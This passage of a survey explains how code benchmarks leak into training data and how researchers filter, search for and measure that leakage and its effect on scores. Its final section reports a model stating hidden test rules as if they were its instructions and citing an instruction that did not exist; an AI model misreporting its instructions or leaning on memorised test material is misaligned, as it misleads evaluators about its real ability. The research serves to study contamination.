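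Short solutions cause a different problem, false matches, because programmers often write the same few lines independently. *CIDR* (Savenkov, 2026) describes a filter on code that companies had never published, where copies of benchmark tasks should be rare. The filter deleted any file that shared 13 consecutive tokens with a solution from HumanEval, MBPP or their translations into four other languages. It removed 907 of 404,720 files, 380 of which matched a solution to the same task, a common way of splitting a list in PHP. Savenkov thinks most of the 907 were not copies but removed them anyway, judging a missed copy to be worse than a false match.

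That seems right for a small benchmark, since the filter removed only 0.22% of the files. But the deleted files contain the kind of code that the benchmark tests. If a much stricter filter removed most examples of splitting a list, the model might get worse at that task, and its benchmark score would then be too low instead of too high.

The cost also rises suddenly as the filter gets stricter. Liu and colleagues report how much of their training data remained after they filtered out the passages that their models could complete:

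| Shared run that triggers deletion | Tokens kept |
|---|---|
| 50 tokens (exact copy) | 99.95% |
| 20 tokens | 99.38% |
| 10 tokens | 98.38% |
| 5 tokens | 69.05% |

The passages made up about 0.02% of the 1.6-billion-parameter model's training data, yet the strictest filter deleted 31% of it. Filtering out a benchmark with a few hundred tasks would delete much less data than filtering out 150,000 passages. But code probably repeats short runs of tokens even more than prose does. `for i in range(` is five tokens, and deleting everything that contains it would remove a large part of all Python code.

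Filters that compare embeddings have a similar problem. Yang, Chiang and colleagues tried to find a single similarity threshold that worked for several subjects in MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test. A threshold of 0.8 worked for algebra but missed reworded sociology questions, while a threshold of 0.4 flagged many unrelated algebra questions.

For SWE-bench, even a filter that looks only for exact matches can delete too much. Django's source code has included the fix to its username check since 2019, so a filter that looks for the corrected line will find it there. StarCoder2's rule of removing the whole file would then delete the file that checks usernames. Applied to every SWE-bench task, the rule would remove many of the most frequently edited files from 12 popular Python libraries, and a developer has good reason to keep those files.

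## Searching an open corpus for leaked items, and what they do to scores

When a corpus is public, researchers can search it after training and count the benchmark items that remain after filtering. The count depends heavily on how they search. For MBPP, three teams found 0.4%, 20.8% and 100% of the tasks.

### Three searches

In *Quantifying Contamination in Evaluating Code Generation Capabilities of Language Models*, Riddell, Ni and Cohan (2024) searched two corpora for the reference solutions to HumanEval and to 500 MBPP tasks. One was 60 GB of Python from The Stack, on which BigCode had trained its StarCoderBase models. The other was the GitHub portion of The Pile, a 2020 collection of text and code.

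The team slid a window the length of each solution through the code, one character at a time, and scored how closely the text inside matched the solution. An exact copy scores 100, and each edit needed to turn the text into the solution lowers the score. For each task, the team kept the 500 best matches and used a plagiarism checker for student code to compare their syntax trees with the solution's. The tree comparison catches copies with renamed identifiers, while the edit score also works on commented-out code, which has no syntax tree. A task counted as seen if either score reached 100 for any match.

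The team found perfect matches in The Stack for 18.9% of HumanEval and 20.8% of MBPP, although BigCode had already filtered the data for exact text from both benchmarks. In The Pile, the figures were 12.2% and 3.6%. The figures are much higher when looser matches count. In The Stack, 39.6% of HumanEval has a match with a similarity score above 90, and 63.4% has one above 80.

*LessLeak-Bench* covered far more benchmarks with a coarser comparison. Pairing about 109,000 benchmark items with StarCoder's files gave 1.7 trillion pairs to compare. MinHash flagged fewer than 7,000 of them for people to check. The average share of leaked items was 4.8% for Python benchmarks, 2.8% for Java and 0.7% for C and C++.

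These averages give every benchmark equal weight, so one small benchmark can raise them sharply. QuixBugs has only 40 programs, and all of them leaked because the training data included a copy of its repository. Without QuixBugs, the Python average drops to 2.0%. Java's average drops to 0.7% without BigCloneBench, a test of finding duplicated code, where 55.7% of the items leaked. Across all the Python benchmarks combined, 606 of about 46,000 items leaked, or 1.3%. The paper's figure of 10.8% for APPS also looks wrong, because it reports 108 leaked tasks out of 10,000, which is 1.1%.

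The rate for SWE-bench Verified was 10.6%, or 53 tasks. BigCode released StarCoder five months before SWE-bench came out, so these matches must come from the original projects, not copies of the benchmark. The paper attributes them to GitHub issues in the training data, but it describes searching only source files, so some matches may be project code.

Spiesberger and colleagues searched the published training data of Olmo 3 for texts with the same meaning as benchmark items. They covered all of the data from the model's later training stages and 1% of its pretraining data. They computed an embedding for every text, then took up to 100 close matches for each benchmark item from each of five datasets. One language model judged whether each pair was a duplicate, and a stronger one rechecked the pairs the first had flagged. A training text counted as a duplicate if it posed the same task as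 the benchmark item, posed a broader task that included it, or supplied the key idea for solving it.

By this standard, every MBPP task had at least one duplicate, as did 75.9% of a set of problems from the contest site Codeforces. The Olmo team had decontaminated its data. Spiesberger's team applied the published filters of several well-known models, along with other standard methods, but together these removed only 10.9% of the Codeforces duplicates and 0.6% of the MBPP duplicates.

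| Search | Corpus | What counts as a match | HumanEval | MBPP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *LessLeak-Bench* | StarCoder's files | A similar file, confirmed by people | 1.8% | 0.4% |
| Riddell and colleagues | Python in The Stack | Any stretch of code that matches the reference solution | 18.9% | 20.8% |
| Spiesberger and colleagues | Olmo 3's data | Any text with the same task or key idea | not searched | 100% |

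### Why the rates differ

The first two searches in the table probably got different results because *LessLeak-Bench* compared each benchmark item with a whole file. The corpus can't explain the gap, since both searches covered much the same Python files.

Suppose a solution has 60 distinct shingles (the overlapping runs of tokens that MinHash compares), and someone pastes it into a file that then has 2,000. The Jaccard similarity of the solution and the file is

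$$J=\frac{60}{2000}=0.03$$

The copy is perfect, but its similarity is far below the 0.7 threshold. The file could reach the threshold only if it had at most 85 shingles, which leaves room for about 25 tokens besides the solution.

Now suppose someone saves the solution as a separate file but renames variables in six well-spaced places. With BigCode's five-token shingles, each change replaces five of them, so 30 of the original 60 remain:

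$$J=\frac{60-30}{60+30}=0.33$$

*LessLeak-Bench* used two-token shingles, which make the similarity score less sensitive to changes. The same six changes then replace only 12 shingles, giving a similarity of 48/72, or 0.67, which is still just below the threshold.

This kind of search therefore works well for a benchmark like QuixBugs, where a copy of the repository keeps each program in a separate file, but badly for a HumanEval function in a long file of someone's practice solutions.

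Riddell and colleagues' method can find that function, but it also matches code that nobody copied. One MBPP task is to count the positive values in a list, and its reference solution counts the values that are at least zero. The syntax tree comparison gave a perfect score to a function from an unrelated program that counts the values that are *at most* zero. The two functions have the same structure but give different answers for almost any list.

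The dates of the corpora give some idea of how common such coincidences are. The Pile is from 2020 and HumanEval from 2021, so no match in The Pile can be a copy of the published benchmark. Yet 20 HumanEval tasks had a perfect match there, and 16 of these were among the 31 with a perfect match in The Stack. About half of the HumanEval matches in The Stack could therefore be code that programmers would have written anyway. Copying is a likelier explanation for the MBPP matches, because only two of the 104 MBPP tasks with a match in The Stack also had one in The Pile.

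The 100% rate for MBPP in Olmo 3's data mostly reflects how ordinary the tasks are. One task is to write a function that flattens a nested list, and a different function that does the same thing counts as a duplicate. Any large collection of Python code will contain such functions.

The Codeforces figure is less certain. Only 28.4% of the problems had a duplicate as their closest match, and the share grew as the team checked more matches per problem, but each additional check could also introduce an error. In a test against human labels, the first judge wrongly flagged up to 5.5% of the pairs that weren't duplicates. The second judge presumably caught many of these mistakes, but even if only 1.4% of non-duplicate pairs got past both judges, checking 100 pairs per problem would produce a false match for about three-quarters of the problems. Errors are unlikely to explain the whole figure,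 because duplicates were much more common among the closest matches, as expected if they are real. The first judge also missed 30% of one type of real Codeforces duplicate, so the true rate could be higher or lower.

TRACER, a newer detector by Di and colleagues, rewrites both task descriptions in a standard format before a language model compares them. In a test on 540 hand-labeled pairs, it found 91% of the related ones, while a version of Riddell's method found 57%. The method of Yang, Chiang and colleagues, which also uses a language model, found only 17% but made no false matches. The test favors TRACER somewhat because the labels count two tasks as related even if they share only a core method, and the older detectors weren't designed to find such pairs.

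TRACER is also expensive to run on a large corpus. Checking about 13,500 pairs with GPT-5 cost $129, so it is more practical for the smaller datasets used in later training stages.

### What an empty result is worth

If *k* items from a benchmark have leaked, and a search has a probability *r* of catching each one, the probability that it misses all of them is

$$(1-r)^k$$

If a search finds each leaked item independently with probability *r* = 0.5, it would miss all of five leaked items 3% of the time, so finding nothing would be fairly strong evidence against a leak of that size. With *r* = 0.1, it would miss all of 20 leaked items 12% of the time.

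A catch rate of 0.1 is realistic. *LessLeak-Bench* reports three leaked HumanEval tasks, while Riddell and colleagues found 31 in much the same data. If all 31 are real, the *LessLeak-Bench* search caught about one in ten, though some are probably coincidences, which would make its catch rate higher. The same search found none of DS-1000's 1,000 problems, and the paper describes benchmarks with such results as suitable for reliable evaluation. At a catch rate of 0.1, that conclusion is too strong, because the chance of missing every leaked problem falls below 5% only if there are at least 29 of them.

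The formula also overstates the chance of finding a leak because it assumes that the search catches or misses each item independently. Leaked items often come in groups. Someone might translate all of HumanEval into JavaScript, or paste 50 solutions into one file, and a search that misses one item in such a group will probably miss the rest. In the extreme case, where all five items leaked in the same form and the search has a 50% chance of recognizing that form, the chance of missing all five is 50%, not the 3% given by the formula.

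### Scores on leaked and other items

The *LessLeak-Bench* team also tested whether StarCoder models do better on the APPS tasks that it found in their training data. These are the pass@1 scores:

| Model | Leaked tasks | Other tasks |
|---|---|---|
| StarCoder-7B | 4.4% | 0.9% |
| StarCoder-3B | 3.7% | 0.4% |
| StarCoder-1B | 3.7% | 0.3% |

The 7-billion-parameter model scored 4.9 times higher on the leaked tasks, but that ratio depends on very few tasks. The published percentages are consistent with the model solving six of 45 leaked tasks, each in one of three attempts.

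The comparison also has a confound, because the leaked tasks may be easier. People are more likely to post solutions to an introductory exercise than to a hard contest problem. Spiesberger and colleagues found that easier Codeforces problems were more likely to have duplicates. A task may also require a common technique that the model has learned from thousands of other programs. In either case, the model could do better on the leaked tasks without learning anything from the leaked copies.

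StarCoderBase-15.5B, which was trained on The Stack, solved 71.2% of the 104 MBPP tasks whose solutions Riddell and colleagues had found in that corpus, and 33.8% of the others. To check whether the 104 tasks were just easier, they also tested CodeGen-NL-16B, which was trained on The Pile instead. It solved 11.5% of the 104, compared with 19.6% of all 500 tasks, so the 104 seem to have been harder than average for a model that hadn't been trained on the solutions.

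This is good evidence that the training data made a difference, though not necessarily the matching solutions. The Stack contains many collections of practice exercises, and StarCoderBase may have learned to solve that style of problem from the collections as a whole. The check doesn't work for HumanEval, because most HumanEval tasks with a match in The Pile also have one in The Stack.

Having the solution in the corpus doesn't always help a model. In one MBPP task, the model has to find the closest number smaller than *n*, and the solution returns *n* − 1. Similar code occurs at least ten times in The Stack, but StarCoderBase still failed the task, probably because nothing connected such generic code to that description.

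Other comparisons between contaminated and clean code have found the opposite. *Concerned with Data Contamination?* (2024) reports that code models generally did better on recent, curated or restructured code than on code from their training data. Leakage can't explain that, so other differences between two sets of tasks can outweigh its effect.

### Inserting test items on purpose

A controlled experiment avoids the confound by training two models on nearly the same data, one with the test items and one without, and giving both the same test. The most detailed such experiment uses mathematics instead of code. In *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) trained models with 34 million to 344 million parameters from scratch. They added between 0 and 3,162 copies of the MATH benchmark's test set, which has 5,000 competition problems, to the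 training data. Like a coding task, each problem requires the model to write out a full solution.

Up to ten copies barely affected the scores, but around 100 copies raised them nearly to the maximum. For the largest model, 100 copies made up about 2% of the training data, a far higher share than a coding benchmark is likely to reach by accident.

The models' loss on the text of the solutions was much more sensitive. For each number of copies *R*, the team fitted the formula

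$$L(C,R)=E(R)+\frac{C_0(R)}{C^{\alpha(R)}}$$

where *C* is the amount of computation used in training and *E*(*R*) is the loss that would remain with unlimited computation. *E* was 3.594 without any copies and 0.035 with 316. Almost every model trained with even one copy had a loss below 3.594. If the formula holds, no amount of training on the clean data could match the effect of a single copy. That is a big "if" for a curve fitted to such small models, and a lower loss on the solutions didn't bring noticeably more correct answers until there were many more copies.

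Larger models gained more from the same number of copies. But when the team reworded the problems or changed their numbers, no model solved more than 0.04% of them at any number of copies the paper reports. This seems to conflict with the results of Yang, Chiang and colleagues, whose models gained a lot from training on rewritten HumanEval tasks. The results probably differ because their models could already solve a third of HumanEval and could adapt a familiar solution. A model with 344 million parameters has almost no ability to solve competition math, so it can only reproduce memorized solutions.

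Long solutions are harder to recite. If a model has a 99% chance of getting each token right, it reproduces a 100-token solution 37% of the time and a 400-token solution 2% of the time. Schaeffer and colleagues saw a similar pattern when they raised the temperature, a setting that makes a model choose less likely tokens more often. With 316 copies in the training data, raising it from 0 to 1 lowered the largest model's accuracy by about 45% on solutions of up to 100 tokens and by nearly 100% on those of 400 tokens. Many coding solutions are short, such as the Django username fix, which changes only two places. A program can also differ from the reference solution and still pass the tests, so recitation errors should matter less for code than for text that must be copied exactly.

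### Further training can hide the effect

After training on a leaked item, a model usually trains on a great deal of other data. Schaeffer and colleagues extended training to as much as 16 times the original amount, using only new text. This lowered test loss for models that had trained on few or no copies of the leaked material, but raised it for models that had trained on many, because they were forgetting what they had memorized.

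In *The Impact of Post-training on Data Contamination*, Kocyigit and Yildirim (2026) trained four existing models, with 0.5 to 4 billion parameters, on another 25 billion tokens. For one version of each model, they inserted five copies of the test sets of MBPP, a coding benchmark, and GSM8K into the first 2 billion tokens. Scores rose sharply when the models reached the copies, more on MBPP than on GSM8K. By the end of the 25 billion tokens, the contaminated models had no consistent advantage.

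The advantage came back when the team trained both versions further on clean practice problems. They used either supervised finetuning, in which the model learns from worked answers, or reinforcement learning, in which it tries problems and gets rewarded for good answers. In nearly every case the team reports, the contaminated model then scored more than 2 points above the clean one, and the largest gap was about 4 points.

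The team also tested the contaminated models on HumanEval, which it hadn't inserted into the training data, to see whether they had become better at programming. After supervised finetuning, the models had an advantage only on MBPP. After reinforcement learning, they also had a smaller advantage on HumanEval, so they may have learned something useful from the MBPP tasks.

The gaps are small for a test of this size. If two models each solve about half of MBPP's 500 test tasks, the 95% margin of error on the difference is around 6 points. The paper's margins also leave out the variation between training runs with different random seeds. The evidence therefore comes from the similar pattern across models and benchmarks rather than from any single gap. Still, the result is a problem for developers who check for contamination only after pretraining, since a model can show no sign of it at that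 point and gain an advantage from the leak later.

Schaeffer and colleagues found that finetuning on practice problems lowered the test loss of models with fewer than ten copies in their training data and raised it for those with more. Kocyigit and Yildirim used five copies, so their results don't necessarily conflict with this.

### Descriptions and code have to appear together

A corpus may contain a task's solution without its description, or both in separate files. In *Contamination Means Overestimation?* (2025), Yang, Lin and colleagues tested these cases for code. They trained two small models, RoBERTa and GPT-2, from scratch and inserted test items into the training data in four ways: only the input, only the output, both in separate places, or both together.

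They couldn't retrain the larger StarCoder and LLaMA models, so they took sets of 100 functions from the models' training data and made a copy of each set with the variables and functions renamed. A model that has memorized the originals should do better on them than on the renamed copies.

The large models did significantly better only when a description and its code had appeared together in the training data. Their code was then 6–22% closer to the reference solution by two measures of text and code similarity. StarCoder scored 27.9 on original Java functions and 25.4 on renamed ones by one of these measures. When only the code had been in the training data and the team wrote a new description, the models did no better on the originals.

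The results measure similarity to the reference solution, and a program can become more similar to it without passing more tests. The team ran each test five times on the same 100 functions, so its significance tests don't show how much the results would vary with other functions. The less natural names probably aren't the main reason scores dropped after renaming. They could make code harder to predict, but the team also renamed functions in the code-only test, and scores didn't drop there.

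If the finding holds more widely, the number of solutions in a corpus overstates the leakage that affects scores. A HumanEval answer would do little to raise a model's score unless it appeared below its docstring. The pull requests in StarCoder2's training data would then be more worrying, because each one puts the description of a change next to the change itself.

The finding is hard to reconcile with the large MBPP advantage that Riddell and colleagues measured after searching only for solutions. One possible explanation is that many of the files they found also contained the task description, perhaps reworded enough to get past BigCode's filter.

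For the small models, later training mattered more than how the items were inserted. GPT-2 showed a large effect right after pretraining or after a little finetuning, but no significant effect after 50 passes over the finetuning data, even for descriptions and code together. Kocyigit and Yildirim's finetuning was probably closer to the light finetuning, which would explain why it revealed the effect instead of erasing it.

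### Gains on tasks that didn't leak

Leaked items can also improve a model's results on the rest of the benchmark. Spiesberger and colleagues finetuned Olmo 3 on copies of half of a set of MBPP tasks and tested it on both halves and on HumanEval. These are the percentages it answered correctly:

| Training data | Tasks with copies | Other MBPP tasks | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| No finetuning | 46.4% | 46.4% | 55.3% |
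| Exact copies | 63.0% | 48.8% | 49.2% |
| Reworded copies | 55.1% | 53.6% | 67.0% |
| Similar texts that aren't duplicates | – | 48.8% | 53.1% |

The score without finetuning is for the whole set. Exact copies helped mostly on the copied tasks. Reworded copies helped about half as much on those tasks, but they helped nearly as much on the other MBPP tasks as on the copied ones, and they raised the HumanEval score by almost 12 points. Each figure has a standard error of three to four points, so the gains on the other MBPP tasks are uncertain. The HumanEval gain is less uncertain, and it suggests that the model learned something general about writing short Python functions.

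The effect of a leak is difficult to remove from a score. *LessLeak-Bench* offers versions of the 83 benchmarks without the items it found in StarCoder's data, which leaves QuixBugs with no items at all. Deleting the leaked items removes a model's direct advantage on them, but not what it may have learned from them about the remaining tasks.

All of these finetuning runs concentrated the copies in a small dataset. To test a realistic rate, the team estimated that about 4 in 10,000 of Olmo 3's training texts are duplicates of any given MBPP task. It then chose MuSR, a reasoning benchmark, because Olmo 3's data seemed to contain no duplicates of it, and added duplicates for half of the benchmark at the estimated rate. Three models scored 10–11 points higher on the other half than they did with clean data. Nobody has yet shown the same effect for code at this rate.

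### Perplexity doesn't reveal which items leaked

*LessLeak-Bench* also tested whether perplexity can reveal which items were in StarCoder's training data. Perplexity is low when a model predicts a text easily. The paper ranked 1,300 items, half of them leaked, from lowest to highest perplexity. If leaked items were easier to predict, most of the items at the top of the list would be leaked. In most cases, only 40–50% were, no better than picking items at random.

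This is consistent with Schaeffer and colleagues' finding that even one copy lowered the loss. They compared the same problems in models trained with and without copies. *LessLeak-Bench* compared different items, from short functions to bug reports, in one model. An unusual function that has leaked can have higher perplexity than a simple one the model has never seen.

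## Testing for leakage when the training data is closed

When a developer keeps its training data secret, outsiders can search a public corpus and assume the secret one is similar, or they can test the model itself.

The Stack is a natural stand-in for closed training data because it is public, well documented and collected from GitHub, where other model developers also get much of their code. It works fairly well for common code, because any large crawl of GitHub will include a function that thousands of projects call. Jain and colleagues' counts of function names in The Stack v2 predicted how well GPT-4o called each function, although OpenAI hasn't published GPT-4o's training data.

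A benchmark task may appear in only a few files, and whether a corpus includes them depends on its crawl date, license rules and filters. A search of The Pile would have missed 102 of the 104 MBPP tasks that Riddell and colleagues found in The Stack. A closed corpus may also contain programming websites, full commit histories or benchmark tasks that customers sent to a commercial model. So finding a task in The Stack makes it more likely that other models trained on that task, but not finding it is very weak evidence that they didn't.

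### Perplexity and related tests

A language model gives every possible next token a probability, and text it has trained on tends to get higher probabilities. Perplexity summarizes this for a text of *T* tokens:

$$\mathrm{PPL}(x)=\exp\left(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p(x_t\mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})\right)$$

If a model gives the four tokens of a short text probabilities of 0.9, 0.8, 0.5 and 0.1, its perplexity on the text is 2.3, equivalent to choosing each token from 2.3 equally likely options. A perplexity of 1 would mean the model predicted every token with certainty.

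Low perplexity suggests leakage and high perplexity suggests its absence, but neither sign is reliable because perplexity also depends on how simple or unusual the text is. *LessLeak-Bench* found that perplexity detected leakage no better than chance.

A variant called Min-K% Prob uses only the tokens to which the model assigned the lowest probabilities. For example, one HumanEval task misspells "example" as "examble". Most models would give that spelling a very low probability, so a model that gives it a high one has probably trained on the task. But few tasks contain a typo like this. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI systems that do research, calls Min-K% Prob and similar probes "noisy and contested".

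A newer test, CoDeC, compares the model with itself. *Structural Chain-of-Thought* (2026), which used CoDeC to check its own benchmarks, explains the idea. Other examples from the same benchmark usually make an unfamiliar item easier to predict. If the model has memorized the item, the extra text tends to get in the way. For each item *x* in a benchmark *D*, CoDeC measures the change in the model's confidence, Δ(*x*), when the prompt includes such examples. The score is the share of items for which confidence fell:

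$$\frac{|\{x\in D:\Delta(x)<0\}|}{|D|}$$

This avoids having to find other texts of equal difficulty. A high score could still have another cause if the examples have little in common. For instance, a bug report from an astronomy library may not help a model predict a fix to Django. A low score could mean that the model has memorized the items too weakly for the extra text to interfere. All these tests also need token probabilities for the benchmark item, which many commercial services don't provide.

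### Completing a half-shown task

A tester who can only read a model's output can give the model the first part of a task and see whether it writes the rest. *How Much Is Left Matters* (2026), which measures how often this kind of test goes wrong, describes several versions. Golchin and Surdeanu compared a model's completions under two prompts, one written to guide it toward the benchmark and one with a general instruction. Wu and colleagues gave models the first 40%, 60% or 80% of each problem from MATH-500, a set of competition problems. To explain why Qwen2.5-Math had improved even when trained with spurious rewards, they compared Qwen2.5's results with Llama's, and results on MATH-500 with results on problems published after the training data ended.

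The longer the missing part, the less likely a model is to complete it correctly without having seen it. Suppose a model that has never seen a task can guess each token with 90% accuracy. It will reproduce the last 10 tokens exactly about 35% of the time, but the last 50 only about 0.5% of the time. Many coding solutions are too short for this test. If a model sees the description of HumanEval's task of adding 1 to each list element and writes `return [i + 1 for i in l]`, it may have solved the task rather than recalled the solution.

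A long, exact completion that includes arbitrary details is much better evidence of exposure, though the model may have seen a similar text instead of that exact one. Liu and colleagues' models completed passages that the team had deleted from the training data, because similar texts remained. This distinction matters less for a benchmark than for a copyright case, since a close copy of a task is also leakage.

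A model's failure to complete a task's text is only weak evidence that the task was absent from the training data. The model may have learned how to solve the task without memorizing the wording, and later training can hide what it did memorize. *How Much Is Left Matters* cites work in which a short stage of reinforcement learning concealed contamination from earlier finetuning. When the contamination came from finetuning reasoning models on worked-out reasoning, detection was close to chance.

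### Continuing past the answer

A stronger test gives the model none of the text it is supposed to recall. Qin, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Benchleaking Is Accelerating*, ran this test on four base models, which have not yet been trained to act as assistants: Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash, DeepSeek's V4-Flash, Tencent's Hy3-preview and Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.5.

The team gave each model a few solved examples followed by a test question. A base model answers the question and then, if nothing stops it, continues writing in the same format. Evaluations normally cut off the output after the answer, but the team removed the cutoff and compared the additional text with the other items in the benchmark.

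After answering HumanEval task 66, ERNIE wrote out tasks 67 to 70 in order, with their descriptions and reference solutions. Task 67 asks how many mangoes are in a basket, given the total number of fruits and a phrase stating the numbers of apples and oranges. ERNIE's copy included the misspelling "examble". Given the same prompt, MiMo also reproduced task 67 with the typo.

The team ran this test on 20 benchmarks covering code, mathematics, science, reasoning and general knowledge. It counted an item as leaked only if the output contained the complete question, the reference answer, and any answer options or accompanying passage. For HumanEval, that meant the function's first line, the full docstring and the full reference solution. The comparison ignored capitalization and spacing, but a paraphrase, a renamed variable or a different program that passes the benchmark's tests didn't count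 as a match.

These are the results for HumanEval and HumanEval+, which has the same questions but more thorough tests:

| Base model | HumanEval, question only | HumanEval, with solution | HumanEval+, question only | HumanEval+, with solution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERNIE-5.5-Flash | 98.2% | 96.3% | 98.8% | 6.1% |
| MiMo-V2.5 | 78.0% | 73.8% | 72.0% | 7.9% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 22.0% | 9.1% | 23.2% | 2.4% |
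| Hy3-preview | 18.9% | 6.7% | 17.7% | 2.4% |

The percentages are the share of tasks that a model wrote out at least once. Each model produced four outputs per task for each of several prompt wordings, so the percentages don't measure how likely it is to recite a given task.

For HumanEval, a match is hard to explain without leakage. A model might produce the same short solution without having seen it, but not a long description with the same numbers and the same typo. A model that had learned HumanEval tasks from scattered blog posts would also be unlikely to put task 67 after task 66, so ERNIE's training data probably included the benchmark file or a complete copy. Baidu may have included it unintentionally, since many projects on GitHub contain copies.

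Matches are weaker evidence of leakage when a benchmark's items resemble each other. WinoGrande, a test of common sense, consists of pairs of sentences that differ in one word, so a model that sees one sentence can often write the other. All four models produced matches for 13–14% of it, including the two with few matches elsewhere. Qin and colleagues therefore don't treat these matches as leakage.

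The low rates for DeepSeek and Hy3 still amount to 15 and 11 complete HumanEval tasks, so both models probably trained on at least part of the benchmark. Their rates may be lower because they trained on fewer copies or memorized them less well. Rates across the models range from 6.7% to 96.3%, which is a good reason not to use The Stack, or any other single corpus, as a stand-in for all closed ones.

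Finding no match doesn't show that the training data was clean, as Qin and colleagues acknowledge. On HumanEval+, for example, ERNIE wrote out nearly every question, yet only 6.1% of the tasks counted as leaked. HumanEval+ has nearly the same questions as HumanEval but its own reference solutions, which can differ from the originals. ERNIE presumably wrote HumanEval's solutions again, and the rule didn't count those that failed to match the HumanEval+ versions.

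A low limit on output length can also hide leaks. The limit was 256 tokens for MBPP but 1,024 for MBPP+, which reuses MBPP questions with more tests. ERNIE wrote out 25.4% of MBPP's descriptions and 44.7% of MBPP+'s. The longer limit probably explains part of the gap, though the two sets don't contain exactly the same tasks.

### The Anti-Hack score

To see how much the models' benchmark scores depend on leaked items, Qin and colleagues calculated what they call an Anti-Hack score. If *s*ᵢ is the model's score on item *i*, *N* is the number of items and *L* is the set of leaked ones, it is

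$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i\notin L}s_i$$

Every leaked item counts as wrong, but the total number of items stays the same. For HumanEval, the highest Anti-Hack score a model can get is therefore the share of tasks that didn't match. The last column below divides the Anti-Hack score by that maximum, which gives the share of unmatched tasks the model solved:

| Base model | Original score | Anti-Hack score | Highest possible | Unmatched tasks solved |
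|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERNIE-5.5-Flash | 100.00 | 3.66 | 3.7 | 100% |
| MiMo-V2.5 | 98.78 | 25.76 | 26.2 | 98% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 76.37 | 67.84 | 90.9 | 75% |
| Hy3-preview | 88.72 | 82.62 | 93.3 | 89% |

ERNIE's score of 3.66 comes from only six HumanEval tasks, all of which it solved. It could probably have solved many of the other 158 without having trained on them, but the test can't show how many, so its score without leakage could be anywhere from 3.66 to 100.

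The Anti-Hack score is therefore a lower bound only if the test found every leaked item. On HumanEval+, ERNIE's Anti-Hack score is 78.66 because the strict rule missed most of the leaked tasks. The score fell to 1.22 when the team counted a task as leaked if the question alone matched.

The share of unmatched tasks that a model solves is also an unreliable estimate of its ability, because some of those tasks may have leaked without a match, and matched and unmatched tasks may differ in difficulty. On the GPQA science questions, ERNIE correctly answered 118 of the 155 matched questions (76%) and 50% of the rest, as we would expect if leakage helped. On MBPP, it solved 45 of the 46 matched tasks (98%) and 92% of the others, so any benefit from leakage was small.

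Averaged over all 20 benchmarks, ERNIE drops from 85.17 to 68.55 and goes from first to last of the four models. MiMo drops from 80.01 to 75.03, Hy3 from 79.86 to 78.55 and DeepSeek from 77.95 to 76.48. ERNIE's drop is a good reason to distrust its lead, but it doesn't show that ERNIE is the weakest model. The average also deducts the WinoGrande matches, which the team doesn't consider evidence of leakage. Those matches account for about half a point of each model's loss, roughly a third of the loss for DeepSeek and Hy3.

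### Asking for details that are not in the prompt

Testers usually can't make a commercial chat model continue raw text in this way, but they can prompt it for details it may have memorized. In its February 2026 audit of SWE-bench Verified, OpenAI used GPT-5 to prompt its own GPT-5.2-Chat, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. OpenAI gave GPT-5 each task's label, description, tests and reference fix, and up to 15 turns per task to draw out details. GPT-5 could change the instructions, write the start of the model's answer or try a new approach based on earlier replies.

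After each turn, a judge model rated how much new information about the task the reply contained. For replies with the strongest signs of contamination, a second judge checked that GPT-5 hadn't given too much away. People then reviewed the examples that OpenAI published. OpenAI reports that all the models could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the description for some tasks, but it doesn't say how many.

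The strongest of the three published examples is Gemini's answer on the Django username bug, because the prompt identified the task only by its label. Gemini got the description's title slightly wrong, but its fix matched the original down to the line numbers. Those numbers are part of a patch, not of Django's source code, so Gemini had probably trained on the patch itself.

The prompt for GPT-5.2 included the label of another Django task and part of its description, which says that the login code shouldn't query the database when the username is `None`. The model replied with the two lines added in the reference fix, including a check for a missing password that wasn't in the prompt, so it clearly had some information about the fix. OpenAI calls this the exact fix, but GPT-5.2 put the lines in a different place. The original has them after the code that looks for the username under other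 field names, such as an email address. GPT-5.2 put them before that code, which would break logins that depend on it.

Claude quoted a comment and four lines of code from Astropy, a Python library for astronomy. The bug fix deletes these lines, so they are in the code that SWE-bench gives a model to repair. Claude's answer shows that it had trained on an older version of Astropy, but not that it had trained on the bug report or the fix.

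The audit would be more convincing with a control. OpenAI could have had GPT-5 question the models about bug fixes made after their training data ended. Any fix a model "recalled" would then have to be a guess or a leak from GPT-5's own questions. The closest thing to a control is OpenAI's test of SWE-bench Pro, where signs of contamination were rarer and weaker and no model reproduced a complete fix. But that may be partly because the fixes in SWE-bench Pro are harder to reproduce.

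A model that fails to answer may still have trained on the task. Vetto's *ProgramBench Vetted*, a benchmark in which agents rebuild a program they can run but not read, points out that a model can't always retrieve code it has seen. It compares this to the "reversal curse", in which a model that learned "A is B" often can't answer a question that starts from B. Similarly, a model might recall a fix when it sees the bug report but not when it sees only the task's label.

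### Hidden test rules in Terminal-Bench

Models sometimes reproduce memorized details without being prompted for them, as when GPT-5.2's reasoning mentioned Django's `edit_only` parameter. More evidence came in the fall of 2026 from Terminal-Bench 4.0, which tests agents on command-line tasks. The agent gets instructions but doesn't see the tests. The benchmark's announcement describes corrected tasks, new time and memory limits, and the removal of tasks that had become too easy. Many of the tasks presumably come from earlier versions, so a model could have been trained on them before version 4.0 was released.

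On November 3, Joachim Schaeffer and Tilman Räuker published *Kimi K3.1 Pro Recalls and Enforces Hidden Test Rules*. According to Qin and colleagues, Schaeffer and Räuker found that this model, from the Chinese company Moonshot, stated rules from the hidden tests as if they were part of its instructions in 23.3% of attempts, while its predecessor, Kimi K3, never did. When the two researchers edited a task to contradict such a rule, K3.1 Pro still followed the old rule.

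Qin and colleagues repeated part of the study with one attempt per task. While solving tasks, K3.1 Pro stated apparent hidden rules on 9 of 63 tasks, and K3 on 1. The team also wrote the opening of each model's reasoning to lead it to list its instructions. K3.1 Pro then listed apparent hidden rules on 34 of 66 tasks, and K3 on 6. A language model judged the responses, so some of these cases may be mistakes.

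In one task, K3.1 Pro had to write four-part harmony in the style of Bach. The instructions gave no vocal ranges, but the model listed all four ranges that the hidden test checks. Harmony textbooks give conventional ranges for the four voices, so it may have learned them there. In a task on measuring radioactivity in food, the model considered an extra correction and rejected it, citing an instruction that didn't exist. The hidden test accepted its answer.

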